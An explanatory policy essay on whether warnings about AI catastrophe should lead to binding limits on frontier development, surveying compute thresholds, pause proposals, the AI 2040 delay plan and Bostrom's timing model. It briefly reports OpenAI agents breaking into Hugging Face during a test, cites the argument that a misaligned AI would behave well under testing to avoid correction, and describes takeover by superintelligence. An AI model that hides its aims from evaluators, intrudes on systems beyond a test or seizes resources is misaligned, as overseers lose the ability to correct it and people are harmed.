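# Should warnings about AI risk slow AI development? Open discussion versus enforceable limits

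## The two views and what they disagree about

The debate over whether warnings should slow artificial intelligence (AI) development centres on a few companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These companies are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Researchers, politicians and several heads of those companies say that such models could lead to human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Few people in the debate want to stop discussion of these risks, but they disagree about what it should lead to. On the *discuss-and-continue view*, people should discuss and study AI's hazards but should not halt development because of them, since delay means more deaths and less wealth. On the *binding-limits view*, discussing a risk does not manage it until the discussion leads to limits on development that an authority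 can enforce.

### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, engineers run the network over an enormous body of text, code and images for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the network predicts the data better. They then set the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it towards the attempts that scored well, which turns a predictor of text into an agent that can write software or operate a computer for hours. Staff test the result for dangerous abilities and for misalignment (behaviour that departs from what its developers intended), use it inside the company, and at some point sell access to it. A rule that applies only to the sale therefore doesn't cover anything the model does in-house beforehand.

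AI development runs on compute (chips, data centres and electricity). It also needs algorithms, data and skilled people, but those are hard for a regulator to contain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists ways American methods reach Chinese companies, such as blog posts, shared training datasets, spies and conversation at San Francisco house parties. Compute is easier to control. A data centre occupies land and draws enough power for utilities to notice, and only a handful of firms design and manufacture the best chips, so officials can count, license or withhold them. Smugglers do get some chips past existing US export controls on China, but chips get out far less often than ideas do.

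Compute also roughly tracks capability, which is why legislators write thresholds in computing operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a bill now before the US House of Representatives would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A hobbyist would not reach that threshold by accident. A modern AI chip performs on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten thousand of them would need about twelve days at full speed, and in practice perhaps a month.

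Limiting compute has less effect than it appears to, though. As ChinaTalk points out, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If the multiple were ten, a company that lost half its compute would fall behind by only about a third of a step. Engineers also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Under the House bill, an official would revise the threshold every year.

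The speed of AI development became an urgent issue in 2026 because AI models began to do much of the work of building AI models, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in four years from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He has a stake in the subject but is well placed to know. In an invented example, the first generation of model takes twelve months to build, and each generation's help cuts the time for the next by a quarter. The next three generations then take nine months, just under seven and about five, and all later ones, however many there are, arrive within four years of the start. Shortages of chips and power would break this pattern well before its end. Even so, a three-month safety evaluation would fit easily within the first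 generation's build time but not within the sixth's, and legislatures are much slower than safety evaluators.

### The case for each view in brief

The economist Tyler Cowen made the case for discussing the risks while continuing development in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), concluding that "we should take the plunge". He argued that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring, and nobody can foresee where AI will lead, so any particular story about its future, including any story of doom, is unlikely. In his view, rejecting AI would forfeit large gains, including help against other threats to human survival, and might leave China to build the technology first. Nor would it preserve the calm of recent decades, which he thought was ending anyway. Cowen did not ask for silence about the risks,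 and he supported work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it.

By 2026 the best-known people who held this view relied less on the argument that prediction is impossible and more on incentives. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, calling the choice between speed and safety "a false choice". He said companies should move as fast as they can and stop when a product seems out of control. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that customers will abandon AI agents they cannot trust and that companies face heavy liability for harm. Amodei (2026) wants to slow down, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives the plainest example of the harm delay can do to people. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

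Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argued for binding limits by answering a later Amodei essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The reasoning is roughly that a warning doesn't itself stop any AI development. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, so even an executive who believes the warning has reason to carry on. A promise to slow down helps only while the company loses little by keeping it. Risk therefore falls only when some authority can see what the companies are doing and can block or punish it. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that favours mandatory audits, says in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. If she is right,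 delaying enforcement would weaken it.

The two sides can hold these views without differing much over how likely catastrophe is. Scott Alexander, answering Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, put the risk at 33%, so he too thought things would probably turn out well. He objected to the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, AI development should go ahead.

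A sharper disagreement concerns what restrains companies without new rules. Huang, in TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026), says that existing laws on cybersecurity and damages already do so. Those laws are binding, but they mostly take effect after the harm, when a victim sues or a prosecutor brings charges. That may be enough when a company is hacked, but nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and a company bankrupted by a large enough loss could not pay damages. People who take the worst cases seriously therefore have a reason to want rules that apply earlier, while those who think such cases fanciful can reasonably rely on liability. The two sides also disagree on matters of fact: how much would be lost through delay, whether companies act on warnings, and whether limits hold when rivals have reason to evade them.

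### From a warning to a ban

Between talking and forbidding lie a good many measures. The table puts the main ones in rough order of how much they restrain.

| Measure | What it involves | What a company may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing a warning | Someone describes the danger in public | Anything |
| Voluntary commitment | The company promises a practice | Change or drop the promise without legal penalty |
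| Disclosure duty | The law makes the company report its tests, plans or accidents | Build and sell what it likes, so long as it reports |
| Outside audit | Independent assessors examine models and safety practices | Carry on after a bad finding, unless someone has power to block |
| Licence | The company needs permission to train, use or release a model | Whatever the permission covers |
| Cap on pace | The law sets a minimum wait, or limits compute or the use of AI to build AI | Keep advancing, more slowly |
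| Pause | Work of a defined kind stops for a time | Resume when the term ends or the conditions hold |
| Permanent ban | Nobody may build a defined kind of system | Build anything outside the definition |

The order doesn't show whether anyone can enforce each measure. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed an accord that includes internal and external safety auditors. This provides for an outside audit, but the accord is voluntary, so the audit is only a promise. A cap on pace can also be voluntary or legally binding. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic imposed on itself a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next, while Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

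An *enforceable limit* is a restriction on development, with monitoring backed by a penalty or a power to block. A disclosure duty is enforceable but doesn't restrict development. An audit becomes a limit once a government can stop a model that fails it, which makes the audit close to a licence. That resemblance is politically awkward in the United States, where, according to The Standard, an executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release. The House bill is at the strictest end of the table. It combines a pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) and sets prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless breaches.

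How tight the cap is depends on the length of the wait. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, at most four to six generations a year can each help to build the next, however capable they become. With a wait of 14 days, the maximum is 26. Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI told reporters that even the proposed legal waits were too short. Companies do not now produce four new generations a year, so even a cap of four would leave room for a large acceleration.

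Delaying only the release of models does not count as pacing. ChinaTalk observes that if companies keep training at full speed but hold finished models back from customers, capability grows as fast as before and the public sees it later.

Some ways of slowing AI development need no authority to enforce them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) includes researchers declining to do dangerous work, funders moving their money elsewhere, and a general stigma on reckless projects. She points out that whole societies follow rules of dress that no police force enforces. If a similar norm took hold among AI researchers, a warning could slow development without any law, which would count against the strict form of the binding-limits view. It is unclear whether such a norm could hold against the sums now at stake in AI, and Grace's examples, such as people coordinating on not eating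 sand, mostly involve much weaker temptation.

### People between the poles

Most prominent voices belong in the middle of the table. Amodei is the clearest case, partly because his position has changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) asked for sober discussion of the risks and criticised people who had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi was unimpressed and took the message to be that AI might kill everyone but that nobody should say so too plainly or demand anything too costly. By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down, though he still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026)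 calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but also asks for legislation that would include speed limits.

Others in the industry combine parts of the two views in different ways. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomes federal safety requirements, but according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* he sees no need for companies to wait for them. Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* describes a plan from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body, probably funded by the industry, and a suggestion from Musk that competitors test one another's models before release. For Our Posterity's earlier *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* accepted that the plunge into AI was under way and called for serious technical work on control. Even Huang tells companies to stop when something seems out of control, and Zuckerberg says that Meta delayed a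 product over safety concerns, but both object to anyone else making that decision for them.

### Three meanings of "distraction"

People on several sides dismiss concern about catastrophe as a distraction, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Some mean that it draws attention away from harms AI does now, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. A Jason Walsh article listed among the readings for the podcast episode *AI & the end of the end of history* is titled *The call for an AI halt disguises the real problems with tech*. Researchers can test this *present-harms claim* because it is about a trade-off. They could show people stories of catastrophe and measure whether those people then care less about bias or jobs, or track what legislators and funders drop when they take up frontier safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*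 (2026), a law firm's briefing, offers circumstantial evidence against the claim. It predicts that the next US Congress will press for laws on workers' welfare, civil rights and data centres alongside frontier safety. However, floor time and votes would be stronger evidence than an agenda.

Others mean that vivid fears make people overlook what is lost when development slows. Cowen comes close to this *hidden-loss claim* when he argues that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which things hold together, so people get gloomier the longer they talk. Testing the claim would require measuring the losses from delay in fields that have a record of it, and finding some sign that frightened people overlook those losses. Grace writes that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a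 year worldwide. She cites the ban to show that societies do restrain valuable technologies. The other side can cite it as an example of the harm restraint may do, although nobody knows how many of those people a vaccine would have saved.

A different group argues that talk of danger serves the companies building AI. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told the executives to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic (Huang and Isaac, *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*). Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei asked for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. This *self-interest claim* can be checked against what companies pay for and lobby for. Anthropic says it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which presumably cost it money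 and so counts against the claim. But Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says in Common Dreams that the only federal bill the company has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

Suspicion of the companies is compatible with either view. Sacks concludes that government should not give them the rules they ask for. Bullock wants stronger rules than the companies' lobbyists have supported, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. A company can profit from saying something true, so its motive does not settle whether the danger is real, but it does affect who should write the rules.

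### Dates

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop developing their most powerful systems for six months. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if the need arose (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Amodei called for pacing on 12 September. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed, but Trump refused. On 23 and 24 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced their bills for a pause and a ban, and the voluntary accord followed within days. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye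 oversight*). Amodei published his outline for legislation on 30 November, and in the first days of December a new group called Irreplaceable opened a campaign to halt all frontier development.

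## The arguments for continuing and for imposing limits

Most of the arguments people used in the autumn of 2026 are older than the events they were responding to. In 2023, soon after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, Tyler Cowen, Jason Crawford and Andrew Ng argued for continuing, for rather different reasons.

### The case for continuing

Cowen (2023) saw the end of a calm period marked by American dominance abroad and no truly radical technological change at home. Since people would face upheaval with or without AI, he argued, they might as well get something in return. He expected readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and he answered, in effect, that nobody could stay on the ground. He cited the printing press as a precedent. It helped bring on the wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he said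 anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.

This does not fully settle the dispute over whether AI adds a danger that humanity would not survive. A war over Taiwan might well end the calm, but humanity has survived wars before.

Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, aimed The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* at readers who like technology and dislike talk of doom. He tells them to take the risks seriously because safety is one of the things progress produces. Early cars had no seat belts, and many X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation before anyone thought of shielding. Engineers learned from such disasters, and over the twentieth century people came to expect testing beforehand. Crawford wants people to look eagerly for AI's hazards in order to fix them, not to slow the technology. He also argues that the public is already worried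 and will adopt a programme that stops development unless someone offers one that lets it continue.

Crawford's examples support stronger limits than his conclusion does, though. He lists drug trials with seat belts and fire alarms as safety measures that nobody should oppose, but drug trials are part of a binding limit, because a company can't sell a drug until a regulator approves it. He fears a regulator that approves nothing, as he thinks has happened with nuclear power. He prefers the US transport department's plan for self-driving cars, under which companies deploy the technology cautiously and in small steps. He seems to object more to badly run licensing than to licensing itself.

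Ng (2023), a computer scientist who teaches AI to a large online audience, was more critical of the warnings themselves. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he wrote that frightening people about speculative risks distracts them from bias, job losses and concentrated power, exaggerates what AI can do, and slows useful work. He thought only governments could enforce a pause, and that their intervention would do even more harm to competition and innovation. He added that six months would make little difference when human-level AI was decades away. This last argument depends heavily on how much time is left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If he is right, six months was about a fifth of the time left when he spoke.

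Ng returned to the subject in late March 2026, according to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026). He now says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to what he calls an anti-AI coalition that keeps looking for new arguments for slowing progress. He also supports federal AI legislation to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

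Some defenders of this view sound much more frightened. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) compares his industry to a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says it is a hammer. He expects AI systems to get much better and calls himself an optimist about aligning them, but adds that success isn't certain. By his count, AI companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure that year and would spend hundreds of billions the next.

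Put together, the case rests on four premises:

1. Warnings make AI safer even if nobody halts.
2. People can correct errors once the errors appear.
3. A halt has large and certain costs.
4. Nobody could enforce a halt, or else it would become permanent.

Not all of these writers accept all four arguments. In 2023, Ng thought warnings about extinction did more harm than good. Cowen adds an argument about uncertainty that, if it worked, would make the other four almost unnecessary.

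### Cowen's argument from uncertainty

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander looks for a sound version of Cowen's claim that every particular future, including doom, is unlikely. One version appeals to base rates: people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, and none has killed everyone. Alexander replies that a more intelligent human species has appeared about a dozen times, and the earlier one disappeared each time, a base rate near 100%. A biologist might object that some of those species evolved into their successors. Even so, the base rate depends on which comparison one picks, and Cowen doesn't explain his choice.

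Another version estimates the risk by counting outcomes, so if extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, its chance is perhaps 1%. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Anyone could list dozens of peaceful reasons for the visit, but a longer list wouldn't make an attack less likely. Against the rule that an unproven danger counts as zero, he recalls the doctors who reassured people early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between humans.

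Alexander's own rule is that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% probability, and that any other figure needs an argument. This has the same fault as counting outcomes, because the result depends on how the alternatives are divided, so neither side can get a probability from ignorance alone. "AI kills everyone" gets 50% if the only alternative is that it doesn't, but a third if the alternatives are that AI makes everyone rich and that it has little effect.

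Cowen makes a stronger point when he mocks nine-part arguments for doom. If each of nine steps is 80% likely and the conclusion needs them all, the conclusion is only about 13% likely. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of catastrophe. But a 13% chance of catastrophe is not much comfort, and the danger may not depend on every step.

In his reply to Cowen on For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner points out that Cowen had earlier said much the same about forecasts of AI progress, and that the forecasters turned out to be right. Many of them were building the systems and were worried about controlling them. Their record is a reason to listen to them, although someone who correctly predicts how fast a technology will advance may still be wrong about whether people can control it.

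Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody has a method for making a superhuman system behave as its developers intend. Since the stakes include extinction, he says, people should want very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Cowen instead puts the burden of proof on those who warn. Some critics compare Bengio's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on a vanishingly small chance. Bengio answers that the chance isn't tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to extinction-level harm. He accepts that such figures are informed intuition and that policy shouldn't rest on them alone.

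The precautionary argument can also count against a halt, because stopping AI would be dangerous too if AI would have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. Deciding whether to halt therefore requires comparing the risks, and that comparison depends on the four premises.

### Whether warnings help when nobody halts

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest account of how warnings could make AI safer without relying on a slowdown. He says that during the pandemic people argued endlessly over how much to lock down, when faster vaccine work could ease the trade-off. For AI, he proposes a crash programme on alignment, with billions of dollars and the best researchers, alongside independent auditors whom the companies agree to let in. Warnings and alarming incidents motivate people to fund this work. He thought that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hostile conversations made the news in early 2023, might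 be the best thing that had ever happened to AI safety, because it let people see how powerful the models were.

Even this proposal goes beyond discussion. If auditors found that a model could help build a bioweapon, or could survive and spread on the internet by itself, the company would have to hold it back until it passed safety checks. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to accept this voluntarily. He distrusted regulators at the time, but he could imagine the government adopting the same procedures if some company refused to take basic measures.

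Bengio doubts that companies will do enough unprompted. He says firms have often chosen profit when it conflicted with safety, and cites the drug thalidomide and the fossil-fuel industry. Developers facing an uncertain risk can also sincerely convince themselves that they will find a solution in time. Bengio has some support from inside the industry. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki's employer profits from scaling, so his statement goes against its commercial interest. The warnings may still have made AI safer than it would otherwise have been, but safety work can improve every year and still fall further behind the systems it has to control.

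On Ng's worry about distraction, Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it draws attention away from present harms. He replies that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of children in sweatshops. He adds that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms both want public oversight of AI, and that both lose by fighting each other. The analogy is reasonable, but it can't show how much attention one worry takes from another.

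### Whether people can correct errors in time

Crawford acknowledges that the older way of making technology safe worked reliably, but that people had to die first. It also works only if there are survivors and the fault becomes visible.

Cowen (2025) has since given a reason to expect plenty of time. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he argues that the least productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of an economy, and that much of what governments run or subsidise will be slow to use AI well. This is a good reason to expect hospitals and schools to change slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress at AI companies, which use their own models as soon as they have them.

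Rodriguez and Cox asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't just learn from each mistake, as OpenAI presumably would from the Hugging Face break-in. He answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. A capable AI that knows it is misaligned has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it, so good behaviour in tests proves little. He also expects repairs to accumulate, since developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, throw away a training run and start again with a different design. Just as a car with airbags costs more than one without, a safe system may take longer to build than an unsafe one, and a company going at full speed may be unable to build it.

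Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this reasoning furthest. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow AI systems through training and cannot give them exactly the intended aims. A superintelligence with other aims, they say, would take over the resources people need to live, and nobody would get a second attempt. They therefore want a worldwide ban. Their institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stay in force until someone can develop superintelligence safely. The drafters concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they think a race would be worse.

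The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to the case for continuing, because the error appeared early, the harm was survivable, and developers could study it. The theory of hidden failure is consistent with both good and bad behavior in a model. People who accept it would therefore need other evidence to feel reassured, such as a way to read a model's aims from its inner workings, which nobody yet has for the strongest models.

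### What a halt would cost

In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Collison, 2025), the businessman John Collison reminded Amodei that he had spoken of AI-driven growth of 10% a year, and asked whether the big risk wasn't that bad regulation would slow progress and lose all that welfare. Cowen expects a much smaller boost to growth. In a talk that New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes, he said human bottlenecks would limit the gain to about half a percentage point, from 2% to 2.5%.

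The difference between these forecasts matters a great deal. Suppose growth stays at 2% during a delay and then rises to the higher rate.

| Length of delay | Income lost if AI lifts growth to 2.5% | Income lost if AI lifts growth to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | about 0.5% | about 7% |
| Ten years | about 5% | about 53% |

The percentages compare income after the delay with what it would have been at the same date without one, and they leave out any lives that earlier cures would have saved. A year's delay costs little income on Cowen's forecast and a great deal on Amodei's. But an AI that could multiply growth by five would be much stranger and more powerful, and presumably more dangerous. A defender of continuing can't combine the large benefits of Amodei's forecast with the small dangers of Cowen's.

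The losses from slowing AI are also uncertain. Cowen expects immense benefits from AI, but if he is agnostic about doom, he should be agnostic about the benefits too. He could reply, correctly, that technology has usually been beneficial, but he would then be relying on a base rate, and Alexander's objection about choosing the comparison would apply again.

Bengio responds to the objection that slowing AI would delay its benefits by arguing that a rational decision weighs those benefits against the risks. If rapid medical progress would double lifespans but came with a real chance of everyone dying, he would rather slow down and get the cure for cancer a bit later. That seems right for people who expect to be alive when the cure arrives, but it is harder to say to someone who is already ill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition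 that will otherwise kill the patient.

A narrower halt would give up fewer of AI's benefits. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, notes that the systems that predict protein structures or drive cars have little to do with large language models, so slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI in general. Much useful AI work would continue, as he says, but the largest promised gains are from general systems that do research of every kind, which a halt is meant to delay.

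Alexander supports a slowdown, even though in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) he calls holding back technology one of history's worst bets. In small doses, he says, it causes needless poverty and death, and in large doses it can trap a whole civilisation in pessimism.

### Whether anyone could enforce a halt, or end it

Cowen thought international cooperation was out of the question, since governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. Crawford worries instead that controls could work so well that progress stalls for decades. Both fears could come true at once if law-abiding companies obeyed a halt indefinitely while others ignored it.

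Aschenbrenner argues that a halt would fail. He says an arms agreement is stable when a country would gain little by cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and a few secret extra ones would not have changed the balance. An agreement to hold almost none would be fragile, because a small secret programme could then overwhelm everyone. He thinks an agreement to halt AI would be fragile too, because better chips and algorithms make a powerful model cheaper to build every year. If the leaders stopped, it would soon be easy for someone else to overtake them. He also expected companies to spend a six-month pause preparing bigger training runs.

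Bengio thinks a treaty needs a common interest and a way to check compliance. He says governments have a common interest if they understand that an uncontrolled superintelligence would not respect borders. Compliance is hard to check because software is easy to hide. He has some hope for chips that would run only code approved by an authority both sides had chosen, but admits that the scheme would fail if someone found a way to train powerful AI with vastly less compute.

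Grace noticed in 2022 that people who feared extinction from AI had barely considered trying to slow its development. They would try to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, but thought that persuading many people to stop was delusional. She suspects that some of their reasons had little to do with feasibility. Many had friends at AI companies, some found the work fascinating, and some hoped AI would arrive in time to save their own generation from death. She also describes a habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, so that a temporary delay counts as no delay and a rule that misses one project counts as worthless. The claim that nobody could enforce a halt often relies on that habit, but a limit that some projects evade might still delay AI by several years.

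Grace argues that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Countries have also refrained from cloning people without an explicit agreement. These cases show that a technology's value doesn't guarantee that anyone will develop it. They are weaker evidence about AI today, because AI has hundreds of billions of dollars behind it and penicillin had almost no money. Grace also lists nuclear energy as a technology that caution has held back, while Crawford cites the nuclear industry as the outcome to avoid.

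### The plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2040*, a long scenario intended to address most of these objections together. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

Under the plan described by Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The planners estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and the size of the data centres that hold most of them. They also estimate that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. No government has tried this.

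From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, and keep it in guarded data centres, where people and rival companies' AIs monitor it. This AI then works on alignment. Meanwhile, companies publish all their research except what Axios' *First look* calls the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began, so that the race doesn't restart with far more compute than before.

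The plan's response to the argument from cost is that the economy could still grow quickly if AI development slowed. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". Alexander says that change would come faster in the slow world he imagines than in the fast one Cowen imagines, and that if AI turns out to be only modestly useful, then he was wrong but little is at stake. He overlooks a third possibility, that AI is enormously useful and would have been safe without the controls, in which case they would have a large economic cost and protect nobody.

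It is less clear about whether a delay could be permanent. Alexander argues that no delay can last because treaties collapse, as the New START limits on nuclear weapons did, hidden chips keep working, and computing gets cheaper until small laboratories can build dangerous systems. He also thinks the dangers that AI could help prevent, such as engineered pandemics, eventually outweigh the shrinking danger from AI. These arguments suggest a delay of decades at most. Yet Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved, and Kokotajlo isn't sure that a decade would be enough. If it weren't, the parties would have to choose between relying on a treaty that was probably failing and developing a technology they couldn't control.

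The planners put the chance of anything like their plan happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Aschenbrenner's 2023 estimate was about 5% over twenty years without such a plan. Someone who accepts his figure would see the plan as an enormous effort to reduce a risk already smaller than the one Kokotajlo expects to remain after it.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that controlling chips won't help if researchers publish an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence can run on modest hardware. The commenter wants criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge, which is almost the opposite of the plan's openness. Someone on the plan's side replies that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for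 the public to judge the risks. Another participant asks what would happen if only the two governments had the algorithm, since each could then run it in secret. Nobody in the exchange has a good answer, and Aschenbrenner described the same fragility.

### What evidence would justify a halt

If no evidence could ever justify a halt, discussing AI's dangers can't affect the pace of development, however many people take part. Cowen's 2023 essay comes close to saying that no evidence could. In his view, a worrying discovery would only make one distant possibility slightly less distant, and he names nothing that would change his mind.

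Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has since been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replies that the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in Nvidia, and that some of it paid off well. This advice is consistent with their fears, because someone who expects AI to become immensely powerful and then fatal should still want to own Nvidia shares in the meantime, and nobody could collect on a bet against human survival. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to whether AI is safe.

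The other writers would all accept a halt under some condition, or already want one.

| Writer or proposal | Starting position | What would change it | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Roots of Progress (Crawford) | Continue | Presumably a failed safety test, as with drugs | A regulator that does not block everything |
| For Our Posterity (Aschenbrenner) | Continue | An AI disaster comparable to 9/11, or credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe | Companies and outside auditors, perhaps government later |
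| Bengio | Go slowly | Strong scientific assurance that people can control the system | Elected governments |
| Rodriguez and Cox (Kokotajlo) | Advance under a ceiling, then pause | A solution to alignment | The United States and China, with other countries joining |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Halt | A safe way to develop superintelligence | The states that sign |

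Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about what to do with it, because they differ on whether release or restriction should be the default. A model might be more capable than any human expert and pass every test, although its developers can't explain why it behaves well. Aschenbrenner's auditors would let the company release it. Kokotajlo would keep it in a guarded data centre, because a model that was hiding its aims would pass the tests too.

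Aschenbrenner also has a reason for waiting. He thinks most ways of slowing AI work only once, because the United States can give up only so much of its lead, and that using them on harmless models would make later warnings less credible. Waiting makes sense if a smaller disaster gives warning of a fatal one and leaves time to act. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years to set up, sometimes decades. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres under the 2040 plan would take another year or two to get ready. So even someone who would halt development only on overwhelming evidence has a reason to want the inspectors, equipment and legal power in place beforehand. Crawford's fear about nuclear regulation applies to this preparation, since an agency with the power to stop a model might use it long before the evidence met Aschenbrenner's standard.

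## Models that weigh delay against catastrophe

Deciding whether to delay superintelligence requires judging how long a delay is worth having and how much risk is worth running. A few philosophers and economists have worked on both problems with fairly simple mathematics. Their models can't show how dangerous AI is, because the modeller has to supply that number, but they show which other assumptions matter, most importantly whose lives count.

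Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people now alive. An impersonal standard would also count everyone who might live later. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so people now alive are not safe without superintelligence either. He therefore thinks developing superintelligence is better compared to surgery than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison.

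### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without it, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Superintelligence might allow medicine to hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

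If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That exceeds the 40 years expected without the launch whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise expected remaining life from 40 years to 140.

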